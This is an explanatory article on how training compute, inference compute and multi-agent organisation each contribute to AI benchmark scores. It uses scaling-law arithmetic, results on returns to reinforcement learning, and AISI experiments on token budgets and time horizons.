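# Sources of AI task performance: training compute, inference compute and agent organisation

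## The three sources and why one score hides them

An AI system's result on a task depends on the computation used to train its model, the computation it uses while working, and how several copies of the model divide the work. Until late 2024, developers got most of their progress from larger training runs. Then OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's own figures, in which o1's score on a hard mathematics benchmark rose both with more training and with more computation on each question.

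Evaluators still tend to report one score per model. Two systems can get the same score from quite different combinations of training compute, inference compute and agent organisation, and the difference matters to anyone who has to pay for a system or estimate how good it will be next year.

### The vocabulary

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and generates its output one token at a time. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Here, FLOP means the total number of operations, not operations per second.

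An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and adapt to it. The model proposes an action, such as running a program, and ordinary software carries it out and feeds the result back as new tokens. This software, called the harness, also supplies the tools, manages the memory and controls when the agent stops.

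A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, for instance, ran agents on 86 tasks from TerminalBench, where the agent works at a computer's command line and automatic tests decide whether it has solved the task. The score is the share of tasks solved. (A pass does not mean that anyone keeps the output or builds on it.)

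With those words in place, the three sources come apart by what each one changes:

- Training compute is the FLOP spent on changing the weights.
- Inference compute is the FLOP spent on running the finished model on a task. The weights stay as they were, and what varies is the amount of work on that one task.
- Agent organisation is the number of agents, their roles, who may message whom, and how the system checks and merges their work. It varies the division of labour, from a single agent up to the 10,000 of one mathematics run, and it can do so while the weights and the total work stay the same.

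### Counting the operations

The standard estimates of compute come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). A dense model uses every weight to process every token. Each weight contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to read or write a token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight to improve the prediction and takes about twice as many operations, 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens.

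Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 1 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP. If a customer gives the model a task that involves reading and writing 50,000 tokens, the task takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁴, or 10¹⁵ FLOP. The training run therefore uses as much compute as 60 million such tasks. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, lifetime inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, since 2N × 3D = 6ND.

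The estimates need two corrections for current systems. The first applies to mixtures of experts, a design many large models use, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. *NITP* (2026), a paper on a new training objective, therefore multiplies 6 by only the number of parameters used in the forward computation. A model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active for each token, uses about as much compute per token as a dense model with 20 billion.

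The other correction concerns long inputs. A model compares each new token with the earlier ones, and Kaplan and colleagues left this computation out of their estimate because it was small at the context lengths they used, mostly 1,024 tokens. In their formula, the omitted term equals the 2N term once the context is twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent one token inside it). For a width of 8,000, that happens at 96,000 tokens. Agents on long tasks can reach this length. The harness in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, for example, starts summarising earlier material only when the context passes 130,000 tokens. Late in a long run, 2N may therefore underestimate the compute per token by a factor of about two, though the exact figure depends on the model's design.

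Organisation has no formula of this kind, but it affects how long a task takes and how much compute is wasted. If the same 10-billion-parameter model uses 1 million tokens on a task, it needs 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP however the agents divide the work. One agent writing 100 tokens a second takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Ten agents with 100,000 tokens each finish in about 17 minutes if the task splits cleanly into ten parts, which it often doesn't. If the agents use 300,000 tokens reading each other's messages and repeating each other's work, only 700,000 are left for the task itself, though the total compute is the same.

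### Who pays, and how often

A developer trains a model once, so the training compute per task falls as the model does more tasks. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) makes this point about energy. In the example above, if the model does only 60 million tasks in total, training adds 10¹⁵ FLOP to each, as much as the task itself uses. Over 6 billion tasks, training adds one per cent to the compute each task uses.

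Inference has no such discount, because somebody pays for it on every task. Ord compares the older business of selling language models to selling software, which has large upfront costs and small costs per customer, and he expects heavy inference to change that. If each task needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks. However, users can choose where to spend, and Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one. Training a bigger model makes every task more expensive, including the easy ones.

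The price per task of a given result also changes over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related argument by Ord, objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast. That is a good reason not to treat today's inference bill as permanent, but at any one date the inference bill, unlike the training bill, still grows with the number of tasks.

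Training compute and inference compute are also linked, because the parameter count, N, appears in both formulas. A larger model takes more compute to train and to run, while more training data raises only the training compute. Developers can therefore reduce inference compute by training a smaller model on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and, according to van Duijn and colleagues, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. It took somewhat more compute to train than Chinchilla but needs roughly a ninth as much per token to run.

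The compute used to coordinate agents is part of inference compute. A good arrangement makes more of the total inference compute useful or produces the answer sooner, while a bad one wastes tokens on coordination.

### Two systems with the same score

In a hypothetical case, companies A and B each build a system that solves 60% of the tasks on the same benchmark. A trained a large model and lets it make one attempt per task. B trained a model a tenth of the size and runs ten agents on each task at the same time.

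| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Agents per task | 1 | 10 |
| Tokens per task, all agents | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Inference compute per task | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Writing speed per agent | 50 tokens a second | 200 tokens a second |
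| Time per task | about 7 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| Score | 60% | 60% |

B used a tenth as much compute for training as A but uses five times as much for each task. B's total compute is therefore lower than A's up to about 68 million tasks and higher after that. The two are about equally fast, but only because B's agents work in parallel. If one agent used all million tokens in a single run, the FLOP would be the same but the customer would wait 83 minutes.

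A and B may also improve in different ways. A has used little inference compute, so its score might rise a good deal if its model worked longer, with no new training. B already uses a lot, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per task. B would probably gain more from a better-trained model or a better way of merging its ten agents' outputs. These are guesses, and the 60% score can't confirm them. A second measurement at a different compute budget would help.

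Developers can trade training compute against inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) examines how a developer who knows the inference budget in advance should train, and compares models at a fixed inference budget by giving small models more attempts than large ones. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which estimates training compute as 6ND and inference compute as 2ND, concludes that the two are not interchangeable one for one.

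Real benchmark scores have the same ambiguity, because whoever runs the test also picks the token budget, the most tokens a system may use on one task. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) report that typical published budgets are about 16,000 tokens per task on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and about 1 million on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. They allowed 10 million on both. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that if the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the reported figure is a lower bound on what the model can do.

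A single score is sometimes enough. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what agents can do, treats the score as a function of spending and accepts a plain score if that function is nearly flat at a reasonable level of spending. If more spending would still raise the score a lot, METR wants a metric that takes the spending into account.

### Two borderline cases

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to separate. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly graded attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes 2N FLOP per token and uses the same arithmetic as when a customer uses the model. It still counts as training compute because the developer uses it to change the weights. Ord calls it "inference-during-training" and says that it counts towards the EU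 AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, above which extra duties apply to a general-purpose model.

Ord cites a report that xAI built Grok 4 using roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text). The 6ND rule undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning. If the model writes ten tokens for every one it learns from, each learned token takes ten times 2N for the writing plus 6N for the learning, or 26N in total.

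The purpose of the compute also determines how borderline cases are classified. An agent that saves notes to a file and consults them the next day is doing inference, because it hasn't changed any weights. When a company trains a new model on old customer conversations, only the training passes count as training. Generating the original answers still counts as inference, because the company produced them to serve customers.

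The line between inference compute and agent organisation is also unclear when a system uses voting, for example by making ten independent attempts at a question and returning the most common answer. *Position*, a paper on AI governance by Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), classifies parallel attempts as "inference gain" and multi-agent scaffolds as "systems gain", a broader category that includes tools and prompts. METR regards picking the best of several attempts as a harness strategy. AISI describes parallel attempts as one way of using a compute budget.

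Making ten attempts at a task and voting on the answer is both parallel inference and the simplest form of agent organisation, in which ten agents have identical roles, exchange no messages and merge their results by a single rule. The tokens count as inference compute, and the number of agents and the merging rule count as organisation.

The merging rule deserves its own entry because it can change a system's score even when the attempts stay the same. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote over ten attempts, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right about 73% of the time. With a checker that always recognises a correct answer, the system succeeds whenever at least one attempt is right, which is more than 99.9% of the time. Both systems use the same ten attempts and the same number of tokens, excluding any compute the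 checker uses. Real gains are smaller because copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

Comparing one attempt of 100,000 tokens with ten attempts of 100,000 tokens each cannot isolate the effect of organisation, because the ten attempts together use ten times the compute. For a fair comparison, the single agent must also get a million tokens.

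## What training compute buys

In pre-training, researchers score a model's next-token predictions with a number called the loss. They take text the model hasn't seen, note the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. More training compute lowers the loss so regularly that developers can forecast a run's loss before paying for it. Forecasting how much the lower loss will improve performance on a particular task is much harder.

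### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that when parameters and data grow along with compute, the loss follows a power law, L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to their runs. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, dates from the period when developers trained very large models on fairly little text.

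Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models. Their equation has separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D):

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. For a given amount of compute, C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when N and D are each roughly proportional to the square root of C. Ten times the compute is therefore best used for a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much text. Chinchilla, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, demonstrated this.

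Part of the disagreement came from how the two groups ran their experiments. Developers shrink the weight adjustments over a training run, on a schedule they set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated losses measured partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model stopped partway does worse than one whose schedule was meant to end there, so shorter runs looked less effective than they were.

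### A million times the compute

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord calculates that with an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss requires increasing compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰, which is about a million. Kaplan and colleagues' chart shows this, with the loss falling from 6 to 3 over six orders of magnitude of compute. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". By the same exponent, the roughly 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would lower the loss by only 19%.

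Whether halving the error takes a million times the compute depends on what counts as error. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, so the whole loss can keep halving. Hoffmann and colleagues' equation gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is a floor that more compute can't reduce, so the total can never halve. Ord considers their curve worse news for this reason. But the reducible part, about 0.25, falls as C^-0.15 when parameters and training tokens are kept in balance, so it halves with about 90 times the compute. That figure is rough because the fitted exponents are uncertain, but it is far below a million.

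Ord gives the main reply to his own calculation on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He says it isn't clear that the error score fundamentally matters, and that people felt a large improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4. For a more exact example, Hoffmann and colleagues' equation gives losses of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

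A small change in loss can matter a lot, partly because tasks often need many correct steps in a row. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 2% of the time and a better-trained one 1% of the time. On a task with one step, success rises from 98% to 99%. With 50 steps that all have to be right, it rises from 36% to 61%. With 500 steps, both models nearly always fail. The gain depends on the length of the task and on how reliable the model already was at each step.

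Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by learning football results without getting better at fixing programs.

A lower loss can also bring less practical improvement than hoped. According to Ord, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and press reports in late 2024 said OpenAI was disappointed with the result. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent would predict a loss about 11% lower, which GPT-4.5 may well have achieved. Ord sees a kink in the curve of actual performance, but admits that it is hard to measure and that not everyone agrees. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* by Tremlett and Ord (2026), he says he is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold, but claims that adding chips to pre-training is becoming less effective as a way to get practically useful capabilities. He attributes this partly to a shortage of good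 text, which balanced scaling makes worse because a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Pre-training corrects the model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning (RL) the model may write thousands of tokens and get back a single mark, right or wrong. Even so, the first gains from RL were large for the compute involved. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of the compute spent on the original pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. But o1 also writes far more before answering, so part of the 29-point gain comes from inference compute.

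Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, tries to separate the effects of RL compute and inference compute using OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, a hundredfold increase in o1's RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Accuracy rose half as fast with RL compute, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

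To compare RL with pre-training, Ord uses older estimates that increasing training compute 100-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. If RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, then matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, roughly one step in the GPT series, requires a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute.

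He thinks RL still delivered large gains for the compute it added, because it started from almost none. Raising RL compute tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

The slope for o1 and o3 is reasonable evidence about those models on that benchmark. The million is much weaker, because it comes from multiplying rough ratios and then extrapolating. Commenters on the forum version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, raised several other objections:

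- Ord linked the poor returns to the small amount of information in each RL mark. One commenter pointed out that a constant inefficiency shifts the curve sideways and leaves its slope alone. The slope gets shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as it goes on. The commenter listed longer answers among the possible causes. Ord agreed that they were part of the explanation and pointed to DeepSeek's R1 experiments, in which answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute buys only ten times the steps, which halves the slope.
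- The same commenter guessed that RL's returns would turn out worse than pre-training's by a power of 1.5 to 2, where Ord's figures imply 3. A hundredfold increase in pre-training would then be worth a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL.
- Another commenter argued that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping, so it unlocks results that the earlier model couldn't reach with any amount of thinking. Ord replied that most of the benefit does come from making longer reasoning useful, and that somebody then has to pay for the longer reasoning on every task.

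Controlled experiments give a different picture of the curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the paper's largest run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

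If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, after which more compute with the same recipe adds practically nothing. Changing the recipe or the model can move the ceiling. In one comparison, computing the model's final step at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. Raising the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but lifted the ceiling, so keeping answers short to fix the slope would lower the ceiling.

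*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After compute nearly doubled, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Forecasts were good for mathematics and less reliable for coding and planning. Since nearly doubling the compute can separate the curves, an extrapolation over six orders of magnitude doesn't deserve much confidence.

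In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models usually solved more problems on the first attempt after RL but fewer within 1,024 attempts, so RL had made some answers more likely and others rarer. One exception was BoxNet, a planning task on which the original model rarely succeeded. Mathematics training raised first-attempt success on it from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from 16 samples of the original model's answers to the same question, but 16 samples are too few to show that the original model could never produce it.

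How much compute a developer should use for RL depends on the base model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that RL results depend on how the base model and the training problems interact, as well as on total compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one law to both pre-training and RL, and finds that RL improves a model faster if it was pre-trained on more text. In simulations from that law, the best share for RL rises from about 20% of training compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The simulations only cover budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP, whereas training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. Ord's guess for the frontier, a 3:1:2 split between pre-training, RL and inference, also gives RL a quarter of the training compute. Slow returns to RL therefore don't imply that developers should stop using it, particularly as some skills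 may be hard to learn from text.

### Better methods

Training compute is only one reason why models improve. Developers also find better architectures, data and training procedures, which raise algorithmic efficiency, so a given level of performance needs less training compute. Ord cites figures from Epoch AI in which training compute grows fourfold each year and the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third. Together, these changes are equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute at constant efficiency.

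The threefold figure matches Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate is about sixfold, with a wide margin of error. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for catch-up progress, meaning progress in reaching a level of capability that an earlier model reached.

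Over two years, these rates compound to factors of about 9, 36, and 256 to 3,600. Estimates of how much compute contributed to a two-year improvement therefore vary widely, depending on which rate is used to subtract the effect of better methods.

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The 2024 estimate uses prediction loss, so it misses most of the improvement in reasoning from RL, which an estimate based on capabilities includes. Developers who are catching up also benefit from the stronger model that already exists. In distillation, a small model trains to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Similarly, Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by the stronger GPT-4o. A 60-fold saving for a developer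 who follows is therefore compatible with a much smaller saving for the developer who first reaches the same capabilities.

It may also be a mistake to express every improvement as a saving in compute. Ord argues that better algorithms have only lowered the constant in front of the scaling law and left the poor exponent as it was. In RL, Khatri and colleagues found recipes with different ceilings. If one recipe levels off at a pass rate of 0.52 and another at 0.61, no amount of compute makes the first equal to the second. (Once they had combined all their best choices, undoing any single one mostly changed the speed and left the ceiling about where it was.)

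### Newer models and clean tests

Rising scores across a company's successive models are not a reliable measure of the returns to training compute. Epoch AI concluded, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is newer and generally stronger. Better post-training is a plausible explanation, given the early returns to RL, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the amount of RL, the quality of the data or OpenAI's other changes.

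Part of Ord's case has the same problem. He notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance on two benchmarks, and says this is consistent with GPT-5 having had ten times as much RL. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, and a better base model could produce the same gap. There are no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can plot their performance against it.

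In a clean test, the developer would train one recipe at several scales, keeping the architecture, data mixture and RL method fixed and varying only the compute. The recipe has to include rules for adjusting settings to the size of the run, or the test will repeat the problem Kaplan and colleagues had with the learning-rate schedule. The evaluator would then give every model the same harness and token budget, and record task scores as well as loss. The developer would also need to repeat runs, because Khatri and colleagues trained three copies of one setup and found that the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02. A smaller difference between two recipes could therefore be noise.

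Their study comes closest to such a test for RL, but it covers only two model sizes, one dense and the other a mixture of experts, so architecture changes along with scale. Testing three or four sizes of the same design would isolate the effect of scale.

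## What inference compute buys

A trained model does roughly the same arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. To put more compute into a task, the user must have the model process more tokens, in one long run or several shorter ones. How much this helps depends on what the model does with the tokens and on whether a person or program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### How extra tokens help

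The simplest use of inference compute is longer reasoning. The model writes down intermediate results and reads them back as input for later tokens. To multiply two four-digit numbers, for example, it can write out the partial products and then add them instead of answering immediately. Longer reasoning eventually stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call, the length at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many fields, reportedly peaks. They also cite studies in which longer runs made results worse.

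An agent can also use tokens to test its work and fix mistakes. If a model makes mistakes on 2% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, its error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and its success rate on a 50-step task can rise from 36% to 90%. But the agent has to be able to detect the mistakes. A bug in a program often makes a test fail, while a wrong assumption in medical advice may produce no such signal.

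Another option is to start again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is about 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a correct answer, because an answer picked at random from the fifty is still right only 5% of the time.

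The formula also holds only if p is the same for every task. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the others. Its average success rate is again 5%, but its score rises to about 10% with ten attempts per task and stays there with fifty.

Without a checker, a system can choose an answer by voting among its attempts, which works as long as the model's most common answer is right. Suppose 30% of attempts at a question are right, 45% make the same mistake, and the rest are scattered over many other answers. A vote over 100 attempts then picks the right answer only about 4% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt, and a larger vote does even worse. With a perfect checker, ten attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Over a whole benchmark, the score from voting levels off as attempts increase, at the share of questions for which the model's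 most common answer is right.

An imperfect checker also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If p is again 0.05 and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it will accept about 50 right answers and 48 wrong ones. With enough attempts, the system will almost always return an answer, but that answer will be wrong about half the time.

A checker is even more valuable if it can judge unfinished work. If a model gets each stage of a five-stage task right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds one time in 32. A system that checks only the end result therefore needs 32 attempts on average, or 160 stages of work. A system that can check each stage and repeat it until it passes needs an average of two tries per stage, or ten in total. Software tests and proof checkers can sometimes provide this kind of check, but there is seldom anything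 comparable for a research plan.

### AISI's experiments

McFadyen and colleagues combined longer runs, error correction and repeated submissions. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. One benchmark consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must find a secret string by exploiting a weakness in a system. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

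On the five main benchmarks, each model ran ten times on every task. In half of the runs, the harness showed the agent whether each submission was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other half, the harness confirmed only that the answer had been saved. An agent could submit up to 999 times, but the harness ended a run once at least three submissions in a row were essentially the same.

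| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget | AISI's limit | Average gain between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3M tokens | 10M | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points |

The software gain on TerminalBench is only 1.3 points, mostly because the comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens and ends at 10 million. That is about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the gain corresponds to roughly 9 points per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving at the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores do flatten out, rising by around 1 point per tenfold increase.

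AISI also reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and 22% on mathematics and academic questions (HLE stopped at 5 million). These are probably relative increases. On FrontierMath, for example, a gain of 11.7 points would take the average from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%.

To draw a capability curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The curve at 1 million tokens shows the share of runs that had submitted a correct answer by that point. This method favours the models in one way, because a run still counts as a success if the agent later replaces its right answer with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, scoring the first or last submission instead lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and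 none on SWE-Bench Pro. The method may also slightly understate performance at small token budgets, since an agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently from one with 10 million.

The cybersecurity curves rose furthest. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the AI security company Irregular, had already found that raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. The success rate rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

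Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high on very small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as more of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The score may still be rising at that point, so the budget with the lowest cost per success can be well below the one with the highest score.

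Newer models generally did better with large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. On all six benchmarks they analysed (excluding The Last Ones, which is a single task), newer models had more tasks within reach, and they solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

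It's unclear whether newer models gain more from each additional token. In AISI's data, performance rose more steeply with tokens for newer models on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no trend on the other three benchmarks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, though the largest useful budget has grown over time. These results are compatible if the trend depends on the type of task.

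McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten independent runs that each got a tenth of the tokens. They counted the ten runs as a success if any was right.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| HLE | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65% |

(For HealthBench, the percentages are the share of tasks with a score above the median.) Ten short runs overtook one long run at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE. On the other three benchmarks, where an agent needs many tokens to make progress, they did so only close to the token limit. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs, but this could easily be noise because there were only twelve tasks.

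### Longer tasks need more tokens

Capability curves often rise smoothly because a benchmark contains tasks of many different lengths, and each increase in the budget brings a few more of them within reach. AISI looked at 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. For each one, it plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed against the time a skilled human would take. The points roughly follow a power law,

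tokens = a × (human time)^b

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs five times as many. Even the cheapest successful runs follow this pattern, so AISI thinks that the work itself sets a minimum and that the trend isn't just a result of agents wasting tokens.

The exponent doesn't fit well with AISI's own examples, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. With b = 1, if a one-minute task needs 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task needs only 300,000. AISI may have fitted human time as a power of tokens, and not the other way round, but this is a guess because it described its technical paper on the power law as forthcoming. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper on the tasks that models can do without written reasoning, fits human time as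 a power of reasoning tokens and gets an exponent of 0.85, so a tenfold increase in human time requires about 15 times as many tokens. AISI's plot also includes only tasks that some agent solved within its budget. If the missing long tasks need unusually many tokens, the true relationship is steeper than the fitted one.

However steeply token use rises with task length, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, was not completed by any model with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also mentions MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

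The token budget therefore affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, the best current models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The token budget also affects how fast the horizon appears to grow. Suppose last year's best model could do one-hour tasks and this year's can do 16-hour tasks, but the budget is too small for tasks longer than four hours. The measured horizon rises from one hour to four, which is two doublings instead of four, so progress looks half as fast as it was. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50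 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the earlier estimate would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months, but this is only approximate because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

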